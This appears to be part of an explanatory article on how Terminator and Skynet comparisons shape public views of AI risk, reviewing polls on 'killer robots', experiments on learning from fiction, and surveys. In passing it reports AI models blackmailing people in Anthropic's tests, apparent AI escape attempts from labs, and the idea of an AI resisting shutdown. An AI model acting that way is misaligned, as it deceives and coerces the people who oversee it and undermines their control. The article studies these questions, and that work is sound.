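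The evidence in these exchanges is people's impressions. One commenter who often explained AI risk said that the film had rarely made the risk seem less plausible and had made it feel more real, especially when he immediately pointed out the differences between the two. Another forum user reported that friends who took careful charity research seriously reacted badly to AI risk. Both may be right about the people they know. A third suggested using focus groups, as marketers do, to find out which messages worked.

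### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

In 2024 a writer on the same forum objected to nearly all analogies for AI risk, and listed the Terminator comparison among ten examples. The writer complained that people choose an analogy for the picture it creates and then treat the picture as an argument. For example, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. The writer asked why the comparison shouldn't be to a golden retriever instead.

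The chimpanzee shows that something raised kindly can turn dangerous, but not that AI is likely to. To estimate that likelihood from other cases, someone would have to count how many of all the relevant ones, including retrievers, turned out badly. The writer accepted analogies as a way to explain an idea or describe a fear, but wanted people to argue about AI itself.

Skynet is fictional, so it shouldn't be counted at all. But this criticism barely applies to Yglesias's sample conversation, in which the film only helps a stranger understand what the researcher fears. Commenters added that most people need a concrete example. One suggested offering two comparisons and explaining which fits better. Another pointed out that the writer's own forecast, of friendly AIs fitting gradually into society under growing oversight, also relied on intuition.

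*How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment*, an explainer on the introductory AI safety website AISafety.info, takes a similar middle position. It says that many in the field dislike the Terminator comparison, partly because Skynet is seen as malicious in popular culture. It then lists what Yglesias and others thought the films got right, and advises readers to treat them as "illustrations rather than arguments".

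### What the comparison takes for granted

In 2022, skluug and Yglesias defended the comparison as accurate and persuasive, but neither tested whether it persuades people. The comparison is largely accurate for Skynet, but the premises still need support of their own.

The premise that AI may become more powerful than people was a forecast in 2022. Yglesias supported it by pointing to rapid recent progress, including a program that had just beaten eight world champions at bridge. The premise that AI may not share people's goals has some experimental support, such as the blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was careful about how much such tests prove. In the podcast conversation *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), he said that AIs that had apparently tried to escape from laboratories might only have been role-playing.

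The comparison also depends on AI having aims of its own and planning ahead to achieve them, which the two premises leave out. Skynet does this because it is a character in a story, and viewers never ask why. Real AI might become extremely capable without being like that. Piper made this a central complaint in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, her review in The Argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She agreed that a superintelligent AI with long-term goals could kill everyone unless it specifically wanted people to live, but she thought the book had barely argued that superintelligence must come with such goals. She wrote that most people imagine "a much better version of ChatGPT" rather than building Skynet and outsmarting it.

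So somebody who says "It's like Skynet" to a person who expects a better ChatGPT has skipped the part they disagree about. Piper didn't think the sceptics had won, either. Companies were already selling AI agents that act on their own, and some said openly that they meant to build superintelligence. Kraus (2025), whose review is titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also thought the book had left important matters open.

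A sceptic can even use the resemblance to films as an argument against warnings about AI. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* begins with a film about the codebreaker Alan Turing, in which he and about six mathematicians design, build and run the machines that read German messages. In reality, thousands of people did this work, and building the machines alone took hundreds. The article argues that stories about AI doom have the same flaw, because in them a single system improves itself quickly and does everything alone. This is a better argument than "it sounds like a film", since it identifies a specific mistake that storytellers make and forecasters could make too. It counts against a sudden takeover by one AI, but has less force if companies run millions of copies that can divide up the work.

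### Advocates in 2025 and 2026

By the time *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Yudkowsky and Soares no longer needed a film to get attention, but interviewers still brought one up. Soares usually set the androids aside and said the danger was greater. He told Bateman that people often imagine "a Terminator situation where the robots are shooting guns at us", or worry about somebody giving AIs nuclear weapons. He pointed out that humans started out naked on the savanna and made their own nuclear weapons. He compared predicting how to fight a superintelligence to predicting in 1800 how to fight a modern army. This is close to the "worse than Terminator" reply from 2022, although the AI Soares described kills out of indifference, as in Eden's account, and need not see people as a threat.

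On another podcast that month, *How Movies Can Better Prep Us for the AI Threat* (2025), the host complained that AI in films is too often hostile in human ways and for human reasons, and called this a Terminator-style scenario. He and Soares discussed *Ex Machina* as a more thoughtful treatment of what a machine might want. Soares said in Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares* that he had seen *The Terminator* but was never much of a film person. He also said that giving a machine malice is no easier than giving it benevolence, so he expected something stranger than either.

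Other advocates looked for alternatives to the Terminator. Press coverage of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, often used pictures the institute didn't want. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Scientific American that every early article about its work "had a Terminator in it". Its reading list, Jones's *Introductory Resources on AI Risks* (2023), recommends an essay that discusses AI through a different film, *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore scientists who warn of a comet. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) introduces a video in which the careers charity explains the book's argument to a general audience. An earlier video in the series covered a real incident in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok started calling itself MechaHitler. Advocates in 2022 had fewer such incidents to use in place of a film.

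Writers who avoided *The Terminator* were still accused of writing science fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares included in their book an invented scenario in which an AI releases a cancer-causing virus, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and poor analysis. Piper thought many people still weren't alarmed because warnings sounded like "the ravings of a science fiction author". In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), the columnist Ross Douthat opened his conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, by asking when Skynet would be fully operational.

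In September 2026 sceptics were using the films to calm people down. R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026) did so in its title. The Daily News column *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026) went further, arguing that people are unlikely to be foolish enough to give an AI control of nuclear weapons because they have seen what happens when Skynet controls them. This is a problem for Yglesias, because the columnist knew the offstage story and found it reassuring.

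The column's argument works only if the route in the film is the only way AI can do harm, which Soares denied. James Cameron, who directed the first two films, is less confident than the column even about that route. GamesRadar+ reported in *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* that he still sees a danger in combining AI with weapons, including nuclear defences. He fears that warfare will become so fast that only a superintelligence could keep up with the decisions. Commanders would face that pressure even if they had seen *The Terminator* many times.

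## The "killer robots" campaign and the test of film references

While safety writers argued about the Terminator comparison, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already invited it with its name. The campaign wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Opponents accused the campaigners of exploiting a fear people had learned from films. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested that accusation within weeks of the campaign's launch.

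### What the campaign wanted

In *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, published by openDemocracy, Carpenter described the campaign's origins. Worried scientists formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, Human Rights Watch published a report on the weapons in 2012, and a coalition of nongovernmental organizations launched the campaign outside the British Parliament in April 2013. Campaigners argued that a machine might not understand a battlefield well enough to obey the laws of war, that nobody might be held responsible for its mistakes, and that governments might fight more often if machines did the fighting. They also thought it wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone. Critics replied that these harms were hypothetical, and that the weapons might protect troops and even reduce war crimes.

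The campaigners' main arguments don't depend on a machine rebelling. An autonomous weapon could do everything they feared while following its commander's orders or malfunctioning. What they feared is therefore closer to the armed androids that Yglesias wanted to set aside than to Skynet's decision to fight a shutdown.

Public opinion has unusual legal importance in this debate because of the Martens clause, a passage in the Hague Conventions on the laws of war. Where no specific rule applies, the clause still protects people under principles that come partly from "the requirements of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch appealed to this clause, arguing that many people found the idea of machines deciding to kill shocking and unacceptable. The appeal would be weaker if they were only reacting to a film villain. In Forbes, Gregory McNeal accused the organization of "using scare tactics"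 and called the killer robots meme central to its campaign.

The campaigners kept the name "killer robots", and most governments still take the subject seriously. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that, by the campaign's own count, 130 countries support a binding agreement. About a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia, oppose one. Diplomats at a conference in Geneva that November could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Nobody knows whether a less dramatic name would have done better or worse.

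### Testing the label

McNeal's accusation implies that people fear the weapons more when they are called killer robots. To test this, Carpenter had the polling company YouGov survey 1,000 Americans in May 2013. Half answered a question that described the weapons in dry military language, and half answered one about "lethal robots". She also asked whether they supported the campaign, describing it to half as a campaign "to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and to half as the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

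In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a post on the international affairs blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter reported that 55% overall opposed the weapons, 26% favoured them at least somewhat and 18% were not sure. She also reported that 53% supported the campaign. The wording made almost no difference to either answer, and she concluded in a later post there that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

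The reasons people gave fit her conclusion. In the first 500 written answers she sorted, opponents most often said that machines could not match human judgement. Many others mentioned accountability, empathy or the chance of error. One person who was unsure about the weapons wrote that they sounded like "the terminator in real life", but few others mentioned science fiction. According to the university's announcement, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), 73% of active-duty military personnel disapproved, more than in any other group. This figure is very rough, because a representative sample of 1,000 Americans would contain only a handful of serving troops.

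The test could have missed a modest effect. The poll's margin of error was 3.6 percentage points for the full sample of 1,000 people, but about twice that for a difference between two halves of the sample. If the label had raised opposition by five points, Carpenter could not have distinguished this from chance. The words "killer robots" also appeared only in the second question, after people had given their opinion of the weapons.

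A larger difficulty is that people who read the neutral wording, "fully autonomous weapons", may also have thought of the Terminator. If so, the two wordings would produce similar answers even if the film had greatly increased fear of such weapons. The result is therefore good evidence that the campaign's name did not frighten people much, but weak evidence about whether films had already frightened them.

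The test also bears on the trivialization charge. A reader of Carpenter's post worried that "killer robots" was comic-book language that would help opponents belittle a serious issue. Carpenter replied that she had considered both possibilities, but the label did not seem to have much effect either way. The label could still have swayed people in opposite directions, with the effects cancelling out.

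Other information about the weapons did change people's answers. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that support rose when he presented them as more necessary. Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that, beyond the baseline, he had used only scenarios favourable to the weapons. She pointed out that he would have complained if she had first described robots that turned on their masters or slaughtered civilians. Her objection is strong if the aim is to measure what the public thinks, which is what interested her about the Martens clause. But Horowitz wanted to find out what might change people's minds, and his method makes sense for that purpose. His result suggests that a reason to want the weapons can affect support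 more than the name used for them.

### Reminding people of films

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young examined films more directly in a survey experiment published in International Studies Quarterly in 2018. They summarized it on the political science site Good Authority in response to Ed Finn, who had argued in The New York Times that stories about killer robots are a dangerous way to think about AI because they influence people's decisions about it. Young and Carpenter thought both sides of the weapons debate had assumed, without checking, that they knew how Americans reacted to such stories.

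Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and television series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they had films fresh in mind, and the other half answered afterwards. Nobody watched a film during the study or read an argument comparing the weapons to one.

Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and attitudes to AI, dates the data to a YouGov survey in 2013. This is apparently the same survey that Carpenter used to test the label, so the 2018 article is a closer analysis of her earlier result and not an independent repetition of it. Young and Carpenter looked for four kinds of effect:

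| Possible effect | Groups compared | Assigned at random? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | People who read "killer robots" and people who read neutral wording | Yes | No significant difference |
| Priming | People asked about films first and people asked afterwards | Yes | No significant difference overall |
| Literacy | People who had seen a lot of science fiction and people who had seen less | No | Heavy viewers opposed the weapons more |
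| Messaging | Viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* and viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek* | No | *Terminator* viewers were more likely to oppose them |

Young and Carpenter also found that only the heaviest viewers of science fiction opposed the weapons even more strongly if they had answered the film questions first. The researchers call this effect strong in their summary but give no percentages there.

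The answer is mixed partly because the comparisons are of different kinds. People were randomly assigned which wording they read and when they answered the film questions, so those two comparisons are fair tests, and neither found a significant effect on the whole sample. But people chose how much science fiction to watch, so fans may have differed from everyone else to begin with. In the same survey, opposition was higher among educated people, those who followed the news and, slightly, men. If science fiction fans are more likely to belong to these groups, that could explain part of the difference between fans and others. The comparison of *Terminator* and *Star Trek* viewers has a similar problem, since people who expect the worst of technology may prefer stories that match their expectations.

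The result for reminded fans is more informative, because the reminder was randomly assigned among fans. It fits the availability heuristic, since a list of films will remind someone who has seen most of them of more robot attacks than someone who has seen two. Young and Carpenter thought that films affected political attitudes only in people deeply immersed in science fiction.

This finding is also uncertain because it rests on a small part of the sample. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people were heavy viewers, with 50 in each half. A reminder that raised opposition among them by 20 points would raise it by only 2 points in the whole sample, which the survey could not have detected. But with so few heavy viewers, the margin of error for the difference between their two groups would also be about 20 points. Researchers who look at several subgroups will sometimes find a large difference in one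 by chance, so someone should repeat the experiment with many more heavy viewers before anyone relies on the result.

The experiment mostly counts against the exaggeration charge. Reminding people of films did not noticeably raise opposition to autonomous weapons among Americans in general, and hardly anyone gave science fiction as a reason for their opposition. Pintér describes a related argument by the media researcher Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers and studied press coverage. She concluded in 2010 that science fiction serves as an alibi, because scientists who blame it for the public's worries can dismiss those worries without a proper debate. If someone opposes autonomous weapons because nobody would be accountable for their mistakes, that reason deserves an answer whatever films the person has seen.

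But the experiment can't rule out a slow effect on everyone. Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons, wondered whether people would fear such machines if Cameron had never made the Terminator films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quoted him and thought that most researchers had underestimated the influence of science fiction.

### Who brought up the films

The survey covered the general public, but campaigners, officials and diplomats do most of the work on a treaty. Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, studied the campaign by interviewing leading advocates in depth and attending its main events. Scholars had often asserted that popular culture was connected to global policy but had rarely observed the people involved.

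While the project was under way, Carpenter reported in Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013) that journalists and independent bloggers did most of the science fiction framing, and the campaign organizations did much less. The bibliography of her 2016 article lists examples such as a Wall Street Journal piece headed "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations" and one in The Economist called "Terminator or Robocop?"

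The campaigners did sometimes refer to films. The same bibliography includes two 2014 pieces by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator: "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", on the campaign's own website, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", for Human Rights Watch. People in the campaign had also told Carpenter that they used the label mainly to interest the media, and she thought this had worked. The Cambridge scientists whose centre became a "Terminator centre" in the headlines had no such plan. The weapons campaigners had made the film reference easy for reporters, so they share responsibility for it even where a reporter wrote the headline.

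Tom Malinowski, who had been Washington director of Human Rights Watch, went further than the campaign. In January 2013 he posted a satirical *Terminator* video on the legal blog Lawfare, as a reply in a debate with lawyers who opposed an early ban. He made it in a personal capacity. By July, President Obama had nominated him for a senior State Department post, so the video evidently had not ruined his reputation.

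Carpenter used the video to consider what film references do in political arguments, starting from a list of effects by the scholars Iver Neumann and Daniel Nexon. Popular culture may have a "determining" effect when officials know too little about an issue and fill the gap with what they have seen in fiction. This is generalization from fictional evidence by people with the power to act on it. Popular culture may also have an "enabling" effect when it lends metaphorical strength to a policy, which is what McNeal accused the campaign of seeking. The 2018 experiment tested the enabling effect on the public and provides little evidence about what officials do when they lack knowledge.

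She then suggested an effect missing from the list. Silly references could calm an argument that might otherwise turn ugly, and help people who disagreed about very serious matters feel that they belonged to the same nerdy group. This was an idea prompted by one video, and it doesn't establish how such jokes affect negotiations between governments. But it plausibly explains why specialists who dislike the Terminator comparison in newspapers might enjoy it among themselves. Everyone in Malinowski's debate already knew the law and took the weapons seriously, whereas Piper was worried about people hearing about AI risk for the first time, who have no other reason to think the subject is serious.

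### From weapons to AI catastrophe

These studies make it less likely that a single phrase has a large effect on the public in either direction. Carpenter did not detect a film-like name frightening Americans into supporting the campaign or making them laugh at it. Safety writers therefore have less reason to fear that one mention of Skynet will ruin a conversation, or to hope that it will win over the listener.

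But autonomous weapons are much easier to take seriously than AI catastrophe. They are visible devices under human command, and by 2013 the news was full of remotely controlled drones. People can understand the danger without accepting instrumental convergence or imagining a machine more capable than people, so the absurdity heuristic gave them little reason to dismiss it. "Killer robot" is also a fairly accurate description of an autonomous weapon, whereas a picture of the Terminator adds armed androids to a warning about AI catastrophe that doesn't depend on them. The label might do little harm to a subject that people already find believable, but more to one that sounds absurd from the start.

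Carpenter's questions were also about what people wanted governments to do, while the argument about AI catastrophe is largely about what will happen. Someone may expect autonomous weapons to work perfectly and still want to ban them, because they think only a human should decide to kill. Another person may expect terrible accidents but oppose a ban because rival armies would ignore it. A film could make both think a robot rebellion was more likely without changing their views on a ban. Experiments with whole films and stories come closer to measuring beliefs about what will happen.

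Carpenter's survey also could not detect a fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues, and all her respondents were American, a limitation she acknowledged. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, note that studies of opinion on such weapons usually cover a single public, most often a Western one, and that researchers still know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence different publics.

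## Experiments on films, stories and beliefs about AI

Yudkowsky's argument about fictional evidence depends on two psychological claims. The first is that people absorb information from stories they know are invented. The second is that even tiny cues shift people's judgements, so a film should shift them a great deal. In his 2007 essay on Read the Sequences, he wrote that a momentary glimpse of a single word had a "demonstrated strong influence on probability estimates", and asked how much havoc a two-hour film could cause. Psychologists have tested both claims, and the first has held up much better than the second.

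### Learning false facts from stories

In *Learning Facts From Fiction* (2003), Marsh, Meade and Roediger ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing information about the real world, some of it wrong, and then answered general knowledge questions. Readers used information from the stories in their answers, including the errors. Soon afterwards they could usually say which information had come from a story, but a week later they were worse at this.

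Warning people about errors in fiction doesn't seem to help. In the first experiment of *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students relied on the stories just as much after researchers told them to expect mistakes. Giving them easier stories, which left more attention free for checking, made no difference either. Readers did better when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error, but they still learned some false information.

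These results weaken the argument that films are harmless because nobody mistakes them for fact. *Memory of fictional information* (2023), a theoretical paper, proposes that people mostly separate fact from fiction by remembering where information came from and judging whether it could be true. Both checks can fail. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* will not start believing in time travel, but may keep the idea that a military computer could start a war, because it sounds plausible and they know nothing that contradicts it.

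Science fiction may have less influence of this kind than other stories. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues describe experiments from 2014 in which readers used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but did so less often when the stories were fantastic than when they had ordinary settings. The questions in these experiments also had known answers, whereas viewers can't check a film's prediction that advanced AI will turn on people, because nobody knows whether it will.

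### Two weeks later

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether a story's influence fades. At the University of Cologne, 58 people read a 19-page story about a student whose family and friends stage his kidnapping. Its characters mention 16 claims about the real world, half of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. Everyone rated their agreement with the claims on a nine-point scale, either straight away or about two weeks later. The table gives the difference in how strongly readers of the two stories agreed with the truth.

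| When people answered | After reading true claims | After reading false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.00 | −0.34 |
| Two weeks later | +0.15 | −0.61 |

The false claims shifted opinion by about a third of a point at first and by nearly twice as much after a delay, which Appel and Richter called a sleeper effect. They proposed that readers at first discount a claim because it came from a story, then forget the source sooner than the claim, but they did not test this. If they are right, surveying people about AI as they leave the cinema would underestimate the film's effect on their beliefs.

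The evidence that the effect grows is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The statistical test compared the gap between true and false claims, which widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points, partly because readers of true claims agreed with them more. The change for false claims alone was 0.27 points, about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

A larger body of evidence suggests that stories have a small persuasive advantage over factual messages, and that it stays about the same over time. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies that compared a story with a factual message on the same subject, such as a brochure. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations at first and by 0.16 at a later measurement, on average two months afterwards. With a difference of that size,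 the typical person who got the story would be more persuaded than about 56% of those who got the factual message.

Stories had this advantage in changing attitudes and intentions, but Oschatz and Marker found no significant difference in beliefs. When they looked only at fictional stories, the later advantage was 0.08 and no longer statistically significant. Nearly all the studies were about health, and both kinds of message could have changed beliefs equally, so these results do not contradict the finding that readers learn errors from fiction. But they give little reason to think that a film would be much more persuasive than a clear factual explanation of AI risk if equal numbers of people saw each. In practice, far more people watch films than read such explanations.

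### The glimpsed word

Yudkowsky's remark about glimpsed words refers to priming, in which seeing a word or picture affects what someone thinks or does next, often without their noticing. In the simplest kind, which is well established, people recognize "nurse" faster just after seeing "doctor". Bolder claims that such cues change judgements and behaviour are less well supported.

In a famous 1996 experiment, students who had rearranged sentences containing words about old age walked down a corridor more slowly afterwards. Researchers in Brussels repeated the experiment in 2012 with more people, timed them with infrared sensors, and found no difference. Two years later, the Many Labs project repeated 13 psychology experiments with more than 6,000 people. It failed to reproduce earlier findings that seeing an American flag made people's opinions more conservative and that a reminder of money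 made them more favourable to the existing social order. Daniel Kahneman, who had praised priming research in a bestselling book, conceded in 2017 that he had put too much faith in small studies.

Yudkowsky wrote before these failures, when the claim was still respectable, but it can no longer support his argument. The 2008 version of his argument is better supported because it relies mainly on anchoring, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Many Labs also repeated anchoring experiments and found a strong effect.

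Films may still affect judgement, but the failures show that researchers cannot work out a film's effect by scaling up the effect of a word. They have to test it by showing people films.

### Watching a robot film

Appel and colleagues did so with 56 students, randomly assigning each to watch one of two little-known films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has no robots and follows journalists who interview a man who says he is building a time machine. The researchers excluded anyone who had already seen or heard of either film.

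Students who watched *Robot and Frank* felt they had a clearer idea of how humanlike robots could help elderly people, by 1.00 point on a five-point scale and still by 0.97 points about two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot or have one care for a relative. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points, and with so few students the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

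The researchers still argued that the film made robots more acceptable indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that using them fitted their own principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Students were randomly assigned to films, so the first step, from the film to a clearer idea of the robots, is a fair experimental result. The later steps are correlations, which are weaker evidence. Appel and colleagues suggested that a clearer idea of a robot might also put some people off, which could explain why the film had no detectable effect on willingness overall.

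The clarity result gives some support to the familiarity claim, since a single film made an unfamiliar technology feel understandable for at least two weeks. But the students only reported that they understood care robots, and the researchers didn't test whether their ideas were correct. Someone who has watched *The Terminator* might feel just as sure that they understand the danger of AI while picturing an armed android. The researchers also acknowledged that a film about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect than their gentle comedy.

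Frightening stories can also change people's political attitudes. In three experiments, Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, found that dystopian fiction consistently made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They found no evidence that it reduced people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, contrary to conventional wisdom.

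The experiments tested dystopian stories as a genre, so their results may not apply to films about AI. If they do, someone who watches *Terminator 2* could become more willing to excuse Sarah Connor for destroying a laboratory without becoming more convinced that AI is dangerous. A researcher who asked only about the probability of catastrophe would miss this. The experiments also found no effect on trust, contrary to conventional wisdom. Most of what people on every side of the argument about robot films say about audiences is conventional wisdom too, and may also be wrong.

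### What science fiction viewers think

Surveys can cover years of viewing instead of one evening. In 2022 Brewer and colleagues reported that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, frequent viewers of science fiction were also more supportive than other people of uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable, neither of which is possible yet. This was true even though films and television often show both technologies going badly wrong.

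This is only weak evidence against the exaggeration charge. Frightening films might be expected to make people more hostile to the technologies in them, and Young and Carpenter did find that heavy viewers were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. People can also support a technology without thinking it safe.

None of these surveys can show that films caused the opinions, because people chose what to watch, as they did in Young and Carpenter's survey. Age alone could produce such a link. Suppose that films have no effect at all, and that a survey covers 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people:

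| | Watch science fiction | Support the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 80% | 60% |
| Older people | 20% | 30% |

Of 1,000 viewers, 800 are younger and 200 are older, and 540 support the technology. Of 1,000 non-viewers, 360 support it. The survey would find 54% support among viewers and 36% among non-viewers, an 18-point gap that the films did not cause.

Researchers can remove this gap by comparing people of the same age, and the analysis of the 2024 survey adjusted for age, gender, education, income and several other factors. But it could adjust only for what had been measured. People who followed science news were also more supportive, and this link was stronger than the one with science fiction. A general enthusiasm for technology could explain both links, by leading people to read the news, watch the films and welcome the inventions.

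### Imagining the worst

Interviews can't establish causation either, but they are better for finding out how people use films when they think about AI. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) draws on interviews with 60 students at universities in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. Half were interviewed in 2021 and 2022, and half in 2024 and 2025, after the release of ChatGPT. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

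The students imagined bad futures easily. Many named *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and about a third of the sample used a title as shorthand, trusting the interviewer to know the story. Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, with better healthcare and robots to do the housework. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap and attribute it to a shortage of stories in which things go well.

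Most of the students did not expect the bad futures to happen as they had described them. They typically thought that films exaggerated a real problem. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. This resembles Yudkowsky's description of a film that people don't believe but can easily call to mind. It is weaker evidence that films affect how likely people think a catastrophe is, because being able to picture a war with robots did not lead most students to expect one.

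Students generally placed the very bad futures 100 to 200 years away. That suggests a subtler form of trivialization, in which people accept that a danger could be real but see no reason to act on it in their lifetime. Films may not be the reason, though, since AI catastrophe might have seemed just as remote to students who didn't know the films. A few students became more hopeful about AI in reaction to how negative the films were.

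The interviews are limited as evidence of what films do, because asking people for the worst future they can imagine practically invites them to name a film. The students in the second round relied less on science fiction and more on their own experience of tools such as ChatGPT. If that continues, older studies may become a poor guide to how people think about AI.

### Looking for people who have not seen the films

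Most people have seen a film about AI, which makes it hard to compare viewers with non-viewers. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey that asked Americans about several films featuring AI, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Only 19% had seen none of them.

In a sample of 1,000 people, that would leave 190 to compare with the other 810. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be about eight percentage points, so the survey could miss a smaller effect.

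The films have influenced even the 19%. In Budapest, 45 of the 60 students did not like science fiction, yet 50 brought it up without being asked. They knew the plots from friends, jokes and the internet. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Suppose knowing the story of Skynet raises concern about AI by 10 points, and four in five people who have never seen the film know the story anyway. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would then show a difference of only 2 points, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the film hardly matters.

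Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in 2019. Asked where they had learned about AI, 40% mentioned films or television shows, nearly as many as mentioned television news and commentary, and three times as many as mentioned their own use of AI products. One American complained that nobody seemed to watch films or read science fiction, where AI "ALWAYS ends badly", and could see no good outcome from a fully developed AI. This respondent was generalizing from fictional evidence, treating films as a track record for AI. The survey does not show how many people reason this way, and people may not believe everything they learned from a source they named.

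### An hour of argument at Harvard

A survey at Harvard University gives some idea of how much people's estimates can change when they hear the case for AI risk as an argument instead of a story. On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

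The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

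Newcomers to the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, so the fall in that group means little. The pattern among the others fits the idea that people were responding to arguments they had not heard before. But the survey asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, and someone impressed by the talk might underestimate how much they had known beforehand.

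The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the speaker was one of the paper's two authors. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just listened to him may have felt pressure to give a higher number. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both.

The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. In 2023, AI researchers asked a similar question about the probability of catastrophe gave a median answer of 5%, a tenth of this audience's figure before the talk.

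Self-selection matters especially for the trivialization charge, because anyone who thought AI catastrophe was a silly idea from a film probably would not have attended that evening. The survey suggests that an hour of argument can persuade newcomers who are willing to listen, but Piper's complaint was about people who won't listen because they find the subject ridiculous.

### How to test the trivialization charge

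None of these studies directly tested whether robot-uprising films trivialize AI risk. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because the concerns resemble science fiction, but they inferred this from interviews and did not test it. Carpenter's survey tested a film-like name, but for weapons. A survey experiment could test the claim directly by comparing responses to warnings about AI catastrophe with and without a film reference.

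The experiment should begin by letting people choose whether to read a warning about AI risk, because otherwise it would miss those who see the Terminator and skip the argument. Researchers could show people a page of ten news stories, including one about AI risk. Half the people would see a picture of the Terminator beside that story, and the rest would see a picture of a data centre. Researchers would then count how many people in each half opened the story.

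A second group of people would all read the article, in one of four versions:

| Version | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Picture of a data centre, no mention of films | The baseline for the other three |
| Picture of the Terminator | The press habit that safety writers complained about |
| "Basically like Skynet, but without the androids" | Yglesias's advice to agree first and then explain |
| "Nothing like the Terminator" | The denial that skluug expected to backfire |

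Readers would estimate the probability of a catastrophe, say how seriously they took the researchers quoted in the article, and decide whether the government should fund work on the problem. They would also explain in their own words why an AI might resist being switched off. Someone who answered that it would hate people or fear death would have misunderstood the argument, however worried they were.

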